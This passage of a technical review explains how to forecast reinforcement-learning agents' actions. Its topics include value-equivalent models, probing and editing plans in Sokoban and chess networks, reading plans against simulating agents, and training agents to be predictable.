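The definition starts with a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent for one step if, for every state and for every $\pi$ and $v$ in those sets,

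$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

The model and the environment give the same average of immediate reward plus discounted next value. One can also require this agreement over $k$ steps. As $k$ goes to infinity, the functions $v$ drop out, and each policy in the set must have the same value in the model as in the environment. If this holds for every deterministic policy, planning in the model is guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

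Value equivalence can break when the environment changes. If a third door at J leads through room C to another box with a prize of 10, rooms A and C have the same value under every policy, so a value-equivalent model can treat them as one room. Suppose the prize in box X then falls to 5, and the agent learns this from A. Because its model represents both rooms as one, the agent's estimate for the third door also falls to 4.5, and it goes right for 7.2 when the third door would still earn 9. A forecaster who assumed the agent had a full map would wrongly predict the third door.

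*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero achieves value equivalence even in an unchanging environment. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They fed sequences of actions to each agent's model and compared the total discounted reward it predicted with what the same actions earned in the real environment.

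For the agent's own policy, errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones, so the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied their training data. He et al. next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The models' errors tended to be larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

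He and colleagues found something similar when they compared stages of training. A model saved at one stage best predicted the agent's policy from that stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models very poorly predicted the better policies that the same agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because they looked only five steps ahead there.

Model errors about rarely taken actions matter after a change, because the best new actions are often ones the agent had stopped taking. In the maze, the trained agent rarely goes right. If its model is inaccurate about what happens when it does, a search may miss the better option even after the agent has learned that the reward in box X has fallen to 5.

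To see how far the model alone could guide a search, He and colleagues removed the policy prior, so the tree search began with no preference among actions. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. In Cart Pole the search still worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search in the true environment. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

That result applies to a weakened version of MuZero's search. The normal search, which uses both the value network and the prior, substantially outperformed the prior alone in all three tasks. A search that used the prior but kept random rollouts in place of the value network outperformed the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

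The prior appears to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, the sequences that the search explored had smaller prediction errors with the prior than without it. Hamrick and colleagues attributed their agents' poor results with breadth-first search, which also ignores the prior, to inaccurate values. But the test by He and colleagues didn't use the value network, so the model must have serious errors of its own. A forecaster who searches MuZero's model without the prior therefore shouldn't expect to recover the agent's choices.

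### Swapping the agent's model for the true one

When an agent does badly after a change, its model may be wrong, or the agent may be using a good model poorly. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) separates these causes by replacing the agent's model with the true environment and keeping everything else the same, including the search method, its budget and its randomness.

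Write $D$ for this fixed decision procedure, which turns a model into a policy. With its learned model $\hat{\mathcal M}$ the agent follows $\hat\pi = D(\hat{\mathcal M})$, and with the true one it would follow $\pi^\circ = D(\mathcal M)$. If $U(\pi)$ is the average return of a policy in the real environment and $U^*$ is the best possible, the agent's total loss splits into two parts:

$$U^* - U(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{U^* - U(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{decision procedure}} + \underbrace{U(\pi^\circ) - U(\hat\pi)}_{\text{effect of the model}}$$

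Two agents from the previous section show the difference in the original maze. One searched fully but wrongly believed that the left door was locked. The other had a perfect model but ran only eight simulations, with a prior that favoured right. Both go right and earn 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. After the swap, the agent that believed the door was locked goes left, so its loss came entirely from its model. The eight-simulation agent still goes right, so its loss came entirely from its decision procedure.

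Correcting an agent's model can reduce its reward, because an error in the model may cancel an error in the value function. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead might undervalue room A at 6, value room B at 8 and have the doors to the two rooms swapped in its model. It would go left, expecting B, but would enter A and earn 9. With the true model and the same values, it would go right to B and earn 7.2.

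The size of a model's error doesn't determine its effect on the choice either. The agent described earlier goes left only if it believes the left door opens with probability above 2/7. Changing its estimate from 0.28 to 0.29 reverses its choice, while changing it from 0.5 to 1 doesn't affect it. More generally, Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two actions, and that a model that is completely wrong about the next state can still give the exact value of every policy.

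They also prove that watching the agent isn't enough to separate the two parts of the loss. In their example, an agent has three actions, and its model predicts that all of them fail. Its procedure compares only two of them and breaks the tie in favour of one that does always fail. The rejected action succeeds with some unknown probability, and the third, which the procedure never considers, always succeeds and earns a reward $c$.

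If the rejected action would always have succeeded, the true model would have led the agent to it, and the model is to blame for the whole loss. If it would always have failed, the true model would not have helped, and the procedure is to blame. In both cases the observer sees the same thing, an agent that takes the same failing action forever. Even an observer who has the agent's model and knows its procedure can't do better than an error of $c/2$ in the worst case when estimating either part. What is missing is the result of an action the agent never tries. (A later section covers other limits on forecasting from behaviour.)

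Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of small worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. The two worlds in each pair gave the agent the same model and the same record, and differed only in one action the agent had not tried. Attribution from the record alone was right 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. With targeted evidence from trying that action, it was right every time. These worlds were small enough to compute exact returns, which is seldom possible elsewhere.

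Replacing the learned model with the true environment also has to leave the agent's information unchanged. Hamrick and colleagues' Ms. Pacman comparison fails this condition because the real simulator gave the search hidden facts about the game. The comparison by He and colleagues comes closer, because it ran the same search in the learned model and in the true environment on tasks that the agent could observe fully. With the prior in place, the search did clearly better in the true environment in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so errors in the model were limiting it there.

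A forecaster with a simulator of the changed environment can substitute it for the agent's model before the agent has learned anything about the change. After the exits switch in the maze, the full planner goes right when given the true model. An agent that looks one step ahead and still stores the old values for rooms A and B goes left even with the true model, because the doors at J lead to the same rooms as before. Its choice would not change until it had also updated those values.

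## Plans inside agents that have no explicit model

Model-free agents have no separate model that a researcher could replace with the true environment, and they are not trained to predict the next state. Such an agent could still contain a plan, because training favours computations that raise reward, and working out later moves before making the first one can raise it a lot.

Suppose two model-free agents in the original maze both go left at J and then forward. One works out each move when it gets there, while the other already has "left, then forward" in its memory at J. Nobody could tell them apart by watching, but a forecaster who could read the second agent's memory would know its next two actions without a map.

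### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Researchers have looked for plans like this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

The agent in these studies is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the standard example of implicit planning. Guez and colleagues designed it in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. In the usual version, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. A small network at the end turns the memory into action probabilities.

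In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%. An agent that plans would be expected to benefit from the extra time, but an agent that follows a complicated set of rules of thumb might benefit too. To settle the question, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested for this by reading future moves from the agent's memory, tracking how those moves developed, and changing them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

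### Reading future moves from memory

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and chose two facts about each square to look for:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right, or never. An observer learns the true value only by watching the rest of the episode.

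The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these values from the agent's memory. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. It computes a score for each of the five values as a sum of these numbers multiplied by fixed weights, then picks the value with the highest score. A larger probe uses the 3 × 3 patch around the square. Baseline probes of the same sizes used the raw observation instead of the memory. The training data came from 3,000 episodes (106,600 transitions) and the test data from another 1,000 episodes (25,700 transitions) on different levels.

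"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each value combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table averages the F1 scores over the five values, so "never" counts for only a fifth of the average.

| Prediction | Probe sees | Agent's memory, layers 1, 2 and 3 | Observation only |
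|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.80, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.87, 0.93, 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.94, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.52 |

Although the probe is itself a trained program, it is too simple to work out much of the route from information about the board. The one-square version has 160 adjustable numbers and cannot trace a path. Baseline probes of the same size did badly when they were given the observation instead of the agent's memory. A wider view also helped the baselines far more than it helped the probes on the memory, which suggests that the agent had already brought the relevant information to each square.

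The baselines don't fully answer the objection. The observation of a single square shows only what is on it, while the memory for that square has gathered information from its surroundings over many rounds of updates. A probe might do well because the network summarizes the neighbourhood, even if it has no plan. A stricter control, used in the chess study below, is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, which also mixes information between squares but has learned nothing. Another is to change the memory and observe what the agent does.

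### Watching the plan form

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually joined into connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap or a wrong turn. From tick to tick, several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

Some of them also changed. In one level, the shortest route for a box led down a corridor, but the box would have blocked the agent's way in. The arrows first showed that route, then switched over the next ticks to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues take examples like this as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. These examples were selected, many from levels built to make the effect visible, so they don't establish how often this happens.

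The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps (15 ticks) at the start of 1,000 episodes. The probes' scores rose during the wait, so the plan in memory was getting closer to what the agent would eventually do. Waiting began to help the agent solve more levels at about the same point in training that its plans became readable.

A forecaster who reads the plan on the first tick may therefore read one that the agent is about to drop. The agent also seems to take extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that it sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Their probe for box moves had an F1 score of 51% at the start of these cycles, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere, and its score then rose faster per step than usual. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three-quarters of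 the early cycles. The circling is better read as a sign that the plan isn't finished than as confusion.

### Changing the plan

A probe's weights for a value, such as "left", point in a direction in the space of the 32 numbers. To make the agent represent that value at a square, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the memory there:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square and $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for value $k$.

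They tried this on levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In 200 "Agent-Shortcut" levels the routes are for the agent, and in 200 "Box-Shortcut" levels they are for a box. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights scaled to about the same size.

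| Levels | Layer changed | Success with probe weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent-Shortcut | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box-Shortcut | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box-Shortcut | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because, in most tests, random weights sent the agent the long way roughly 30% of the time. Pushing the memory hard in an arbitrary direction can evidently produce the intended behaviour by accident. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the standard deviation between sets of random weights was about as large as the average or larger. The probe weights did much better than random weights, though the difference was least convincing for boxes in layer 1.

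Another experiment made the agent play better instead of worse. In 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them unaided, but it solved most when it had time to wait first. Adding the right directions to its memory let it solve levels of this kind without waiting, which would be hard to explain if the change merely disrupted the agent.

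### Information that predicts an action without producing it

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, which is more steps than the median solution of an ordinary training level. This figure excludes the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The probe predicts which way a box will leave a square but not when, so it isn't enough to forecast the agent's exact sequence of steps.

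They then tested which probes identify information the agent uses. They made the smallest change to the agent's memory that would raise the probe's score for a new direction to a chosen level, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match that direction.

| Probe | F1 score | Action changed to match | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
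| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts a success if any alternative direction worked, because the agent won't make some pushes that would obviously ruin the level.

The probe for the next box predicts better than the probe for the agent's direction but has slightly less effect on what the agent does. Both do much worse than the box-direction probe. So a high predictive score is poor evidence that the agent acts on the information.

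The maze with the lamp shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's memory at J includes two numbers. The first is 1 after a green lamp and −1 after a red one, and the second is 0.5 after green and −0.5 after red. The agent goes left whenever the first number is positive, and nothing in the network uses the second. A probe that reads only the second number will predict the agent's choice perfectly, yet changing that number will never change the choice. A probe that adds the two numbers will also predict the choice perfectly. But if we subtract 0.8 from each number after a green lamp, the sum falls from 1.5 to −0.1, and the probe predicts that the agent will go right. The agent still goes left, because the first number is 0.2, which is positive.

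This is the same mistake as relying on the contents of the boxes when the agent is responding to the lamp, except that the misleading information is inside the agent. Someone who edits the memory to steer the agent therefore can't assume that its behaviour will match the probe's new output.

Editing the agent's own direction worked over 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues and 7% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route as "never", repeated this at every step and used levels designed to offer a clear choice. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, on hard levels, and judged the effect by whether the agent's action matched the edit. They suggest that the rest of the agent's memory still contained the old plan, which contradicted the edit. When they stopped editing, the agent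 usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected a DRC agent's hidden state directly instead of using probes. The hidden state has 96 channels across three layers, each holding one number per square, and the researchers examined all of them. They found 59 *path channels*, most of which represent movement in a single direction. If a "box right" channel is high at some square, the agent tends to push a box right from there. This is stronger evidence against the worry about probes than any baseline, because reading the channels requires no trained classifier.

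To test the labels, they stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 path channels picked at random, which cut the share by 41.3%.

Editing the channels changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing through the earlier probes. The success rate was 86.3% for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, against 82.5% and 20.7% for the corresponding probes. The probes had put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, like the unused number in the lamp example. Agent channels scored lower than box channels because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moments when it was pushing one. Editing a few channels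 that collect the immediate next action succeeded 99.7% of the time, but these channels carry little information about later actions.

The network's weights show how the paths come about:

1. The first layers recognise boxes, targets and the agent, and raise the path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square or so at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They prefer to continue straight.
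3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the path, which erases the bad part and lets another route emerge.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights that extend a path encode which square a push leads to. So this agent contains part of a model of the environment, although nobody built one in or trained the agent to make predictions.

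A forecaster might also misjudge how the agent chooses between routes. The agent tends to take the shorter route because paths in its path channels grow at a limited speed, and the shorter one usually connects first. The channels don't represent the lengths of the routes, although the penalty of 0.1 per step would lead one to expect the agent to compare them. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

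It is less clear whether all this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues describe a parallel search from both ends. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent assigns a value to each complete plan and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The later work found competition between partial paths, which falls somewhere between those two accounts. A forecaster can read the winning path without deciding whether the agent is searching. The detailed account covers one trained network, but the main mechanisms were also found in four others. About 21 channels remain unexplained.

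### Look-ahead in chess networks

A much larger network shows similar signs. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally runs a tree search, with the search removed. The network has 109 million parameters and picks a move from the current board in one pass. It was trained to imitate the results of searches run with an earlier network, so it isn't a model-free agent like DRC. It is closer to MuZero's policy prior, so what it has learned is relevant to how far a forecaster can rely on a prior without running the search.

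Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The researchers asked whether the network uses the third move when choosing the first.

Like DRC, the network stores a separate list of numbers for each square. The researchers ran it on a slightly altered board and copied the numbers for one square into its computation for the original board. If this makes the chosen move much less likely, the choice depended on information stored for that square. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, excluding the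 first move's destination and the altered square, the average reduction was 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the destination of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights, so most of its accuracy must come from what the network learned. The puzzles were chosen to have a single best line that the network finds, so accuracy could be much lower in ordinary positions.

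How far the network looks ahead depends on the position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh. Their strength depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square and on whether checkmate was near. The network also evaluates alternatives. When there were two promising lines and Cruz disrupted the squares of one, the network often switched to the other. Probes could also recover the opponent's replies, but altering the squares of those replies had no clear direct effect on the chosen move. As in Sokoban, information that a probe can read may not affect the choice, although Cruz notes that this kind of test can miss indirect effects.

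More recently, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a network's whole computation in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They replaced parts of the network with simpler, more interpretable components and found tactical considerations that they could check by intervening on it. They report that the network processes several candidate moves in parallel.

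A network may also compute a plan and then not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move is left with only a residual probability. The paper concludes that look-ahead works in these puzzles but is overridden by learned priors. A forecaster who found the winning line inside the network and predicted that the network would play it would be wrong in those positions. The final move probabilities would better predict the next move.

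## Forecasting several steps ahead by reading the plan or simulating the agent

Forecasting an agent's next five actions requires knowing which states it will reach, and these can't be read from the policy alone. If the agent plans, a forecaster can read the possible future it has already worked out. For any agent, a forecaster can also run a copy in a model of the environment and watch what the copy does. Chung and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024. Their slides for the paper liken plan reading to recording an animal's brain activity, and simulation to observing the animal in an artificial world.

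### Four agents and their predictors

Chung and colleagues trained four agents on Sokoban, each for 25 million transitions, and then recorded them playing greedily. For each agent, they trained a separate network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 recorded transitions. The predictor's input is the board and the agent's current action, and its output is the agent's next five actions. A prediction counts as correct only if all five actions are right. The test used 10,000 further transitions on levels not in the predictor's training data.

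That version, with only the board and the current action, is the baseline. Other versions also received some of the agent's inner computations:

| Agent | How it plans | What the predictor also receives |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Hand-written tree search in a learned model | The rollout that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Search in a learned model, using a procedure that is itself learned | All rollouts and a description of the search tree |
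| DRC | Implicitly | Its memory at every tick |
| IMPALA | Not at all | The last convolutional layer of its network |

MuZero's search produces too many rollouts to pass to a predictor. Thinker produces only a few, and its predictor received all of them because it is generally unclear which one the agent will follow.

This version of MuZero replaced the standard world model with the one designed for Thinker, which predicts the board itself. Its plan was therefore a readable sequence of boards, actions and rewards.

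### What the inner computations added

With 50,000 training transitions, the plan raised the accuracy of the MuZero forecasts from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, so it made little difference whether a person wrote the planning procedure or the agent learned it.

MuZero searches again at every step and may depart from its earlier plan, which could have made it harder to predict. Suppose the tree-search agent at the junction, with 50 simulations per move and a prior that wrongly favours right, has another exit one step before J, so only 25 of its simulations reach the doors at J. Of these, 13 go right and 12 go left, and the most visited rollout turns right. At J, a new search sends all 50 simulations through the doors, 28 of them to the left, and the agent goes left. The 87% means that changes like this made at most 13% of the forecasts in Sokoban wrong.

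DRC and IMPALA gained less. The paper describes both gains as moderate, but in the slides Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's "minimal". They suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may just be a more convenient description of the board for the predictor to learn from. Later research supports the first explanation for DRC, whose memory stores future moves square by square. IMPALA has no known plan, so the second explanation is more likely for IMPALA.

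Work from 2025 also suggests why DRC's plans didn't help more. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a DRC agent's action one to ten steps ahead from its whole memory at one layer. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes that decoded its routes well, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The memory appears to record which routes the agent intends to take but not when it will take each step, whereas MuZero's rollout is already an ordered list of actions.

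### Accuracy per action

Getting five actions right in a row is a strict test. If the predictor were equally likely to be right at every step, and its errors were independent, its accuracy per action would be the fifth root of its score:

$$0.40^{1/5} \approx 0.83, \qquad 0.87^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

By this calculation, the plan cuts the error rate per action from about 17% to about 3%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. In a corridor, the next five moves may be almost forced, so the predictor gets them all right. At a fork, a wrong first guess makes the later guesses likely to be wrong too, because they follow a different route from the agent's. The first of the five actions is also probably easier to predict than the fifth.

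Without the assumption of independence, a score of 40% is compatible with an average per-action accuracy anywhere from 40% (if failed forecasts were wrong at every step) to 88% (if each was wrong at only one). For a score of 87%, the range is 87% to 97.4%. The 97% figure is therefore near the top of this range, and the true rate is probably somewhat lower.

### A tile that carries no reward

Forecasters often care more about whether a particular event will happen than about the agent's exact moves. To test this kind of prediction, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue in each level and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The paint did not change the rules or the reward.

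Plans improved these forecasts substantially for MuZero and Thinker, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve them at all. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignore the blue square because it never affects their reward. An explicit planner's world model learns to predict the whole board, including parts irrelevant to reward. The researchers see this as an advantage when a designer has left something important out of the reward.

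This explanation seems incomplete for DRC. The predictor is given the board, which shows the blue square, and DRC's memory largely contains the other thing it needs, the agent's route. Timing may again be the missing part. The memory may show that the agent will cross the blue square, but not whether it will do so in three steps or thirty. The predictor may also have needed more data to learn how to combine the route with the square's location.

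MuZero's good result probably depends on its borrowed world model, because nothing in standard MuZero's training would make it track a blue square.

### Simulating the agent

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model alongside each agent, which the agent itself never used. After training, they ran the agent's policy in the model for five steps and gave the rollout to the predictor. One rollout was enough because both the greedy policy and the model were deterministic.

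These forecasts of actions and of the blue square were better than those from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The learned model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one. Sokoban suits this method well because its rules are simple and involve no chance.

However, the comparison is between different agents. Chung and colleagues didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker, partly because these agents plan before every move. In the fifth simulated step, the agent would plan another five steps ahead, so the model would have to stay accurate over ten steps instead of five. The results allow a direct comparison of the two methods for DRC and IMPALA, and simulating the agent worked better than reading its activations.

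Simulation also requires a model that generates the agent's inputs. A Sokoban agent's input is a small board, but a self-driving car's could be camera images, which are much harder to predict. A planner's model can leave out the details of the images and still produce a plan.

### Compounding error

A simulation has to predict a state before it can predict what the agent does there. The model then takes its own prediction as the starting point for the next step, so a mistake stays in the simulation and can cause others. If the model has probability $p$ of getting each step right, independently of the others, the whole rollout is right with probability

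$$p^L$$

At $p = 0.99$, this is 95% for five steps but only 61% for fifty. At $p = 0.9$, it is 59% for five steps. Some mistakes, such as misplacing a distant box, may not affect the agent's next few moves, but others send the simulated agent down a different route.

Plans in a learned model have this problem too, and they can also be biased. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that errors can accumulate over imagined trajectories, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose that in the original maze the model wrongly predicts a prize of 12 in box Y, which actually holds 8. The planner values going right at 10.8 and plans "right, forward". The agent will carry out that plan, so the plan predicts its actions correctly but overstates the prize. Similarly, if a car misjudges a gap, its plan may show that it is about to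 pull out but not that it will hit something.

### Three ways to spoil the world model

Chung and colleagues next made the world model inaccurate on purpose, in three separate tests, and measured how far the forecasts fell.

The first test used a much smaller world model, which made more mistakes. These mistakes may show a simulated agent boards unlike any in its training, where it may not behave as it does in the real game. But a planner uses the faulty model to choose its actions, so its plan still reflects what it will do.

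Suppose a model of the original maze wrongly has the left door at J locked. A planner that uses this model plans "right, forward" and does exactly that, so reading its plan gives a correct forecast. An agent with cached values of 9 and 7.2 goes left, then forward. But if a forecaster simulates this agent in the same faulty model, the simulated agent stays at J and keeps pushing the left door, which gives the incorrect forecast "left, left, left".

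In the second test, the game replaced the agent's action with doing nothing 25% of the time. The deterministic world model could predict only one outcome. The chance that five actions in a row all take effect is $0.75^5$, or about 24%, so most five-step forecasts that assume no failures will have the agent in the wrong place at some point. The forecast actions may still be right if the agent is walking straight down a corridor. Plans can also stop matching the agent's actual position, and the agent will replan after each failure.

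The third test used an unreliable display, which showed the character at a random position within one step of its true location. The model received only the current display, so it could not determine with certainty where the character was or where the next display would put it. Even someone with a perfect model of the game would have been uncertain about the next display, and therefore about an action that depended on it.

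Across the tests, action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker than on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues explain that an agent can still plan when it can't predict the future perfectly. Tree search, for example, needs good predictions of values and rewards but not of the exact board. Explicit planners can also adapt to a poor model during training, whereas DRC and IMPALA first act inside one when the forecaster simulates them.

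This explanation is plausible, but the tests don't isolate it. They compare different agents, and the simulations were more accurate to begin with, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a worse final forecast. In the tests with random failures and the unreliable display, part of the drop comes from randomness that no forecaster could predict.

Plans gave better forecasts of the blue square in some cases, and simulations did in others. Chung and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate model often predicts the event itself incorrectly, and that knowing the agent's intended actions then helps little.

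### How far the results reach

All of these figures come from one game, four training algorithms and a horizon of five steps. The greedy policies also make the agents easier to forecast. If an agent sampled its actions and took the most probable one 95% of the time at each step, even a perfect forecaster would get all five right only 77% of the time. The method requires access to the agent's inner computations or policy, and thousands of recorded transitions to train a predictor.

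A plan can become out of date when the agent's surroundings change. Bush and colleagues added or removed walls after a DRC agent had started on a level. In their examples, when a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent formed another over the next few steps. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in only three of the five examples. They suspect that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. So a forecaster who notices a new shortcut can't assume that the agent will use it.

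In a similar test on a language-model agent, accuracy fell quickly as the horizon grew. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict its next $N$ moves. The best probe, a small two-layer network, was right 66.49% of the time for one move, but the best result for five moves was 7.3%. Random guessing among four moves would get five in a row right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contained some information about later moves. Activations from after the model's reasoning gave better predictions than those from before it for up to four moves, but worse predictions for five or more. The paper suggests that reasoning makes the next move easier to read from the activations but the longer route harder to read.

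Simulation can also help guard agents that operate computers. *SafePred* (2026) uses a world model to predict whether an agent's actions could lead to a high-risk state that it can't undo, and uses this prediction to guide the agent's decision. A language model first extracts rules from written safety documents, and the system adds a general rule against drifting away from the task. The forecaster therefore defines the events to watch for, which don't have to affect the agent's reward. The prediction is narrower than in Sokoban because the system has to predict where actions lead, but not everything the agent will do.

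Such a warning system also has to avoid false alarms. Chung and colleagues mention the risk that an operator might shut down an agent that was going to behave safely. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in one out of every 1,000 five-step windows. If a predictor catches 90% of these events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows, only about one in twelve of its alarms will be real.

### Training agents to be easier to predict

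Designers can also make an agent more predictable while they train it. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, subtract a penalty for unpredictability from the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t\Big] - k\,\bar h^{\pi}, \qquad \bar h^{\pi} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} H(S_0, \dots, S_T)$$

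The *entropy rate* $\bar h^\pi$ is the average uncertainty about each new state for someone who knows the previous ones. The number $k$ sets how much reward the agent should give up to reduce this uncertainty.

The entropy rate depends on the whole policy, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with a quantity that depends only on the current state and action:

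$$\sigma(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \ln P(s' \mid s,a)$$

The quantity $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the next state is once the agent has chosen its action. The agent estimates $\sigma$ with a learned model. At least one deterministic policy provably minimises the long-run average of $\sigma$, and any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate.

In the version of the maze where the left door opens with probability 0.8, each push on that door has $\sigma = 0.50$, and the agent needs 1.25 pushes on average, for a total of about 0.63. The right door always opens, so its total is zero. The expected return is 8.78 for going left and 7.2 for going right. If the penalty applies to the total for each episode (a simplification of the long-run average), the agent switches to the right door once $k$ exceeds about 2.5. A forecaster can then predict every move with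 certainty, but the agent's expected return is 1.58 lower.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the idea in a driving simulator, using PPO with and without the penalty. These are their results for a crowded highway:

| Agent | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
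| k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

Entropy rates can be negative for continuous quantities such as position. The estimate here is the average logarithm of the squared error in predicting the next state, so the drop from −0.88 to −1.51 means the typical squared error roughly halved. Most of the improvement came with the smallest penalty.

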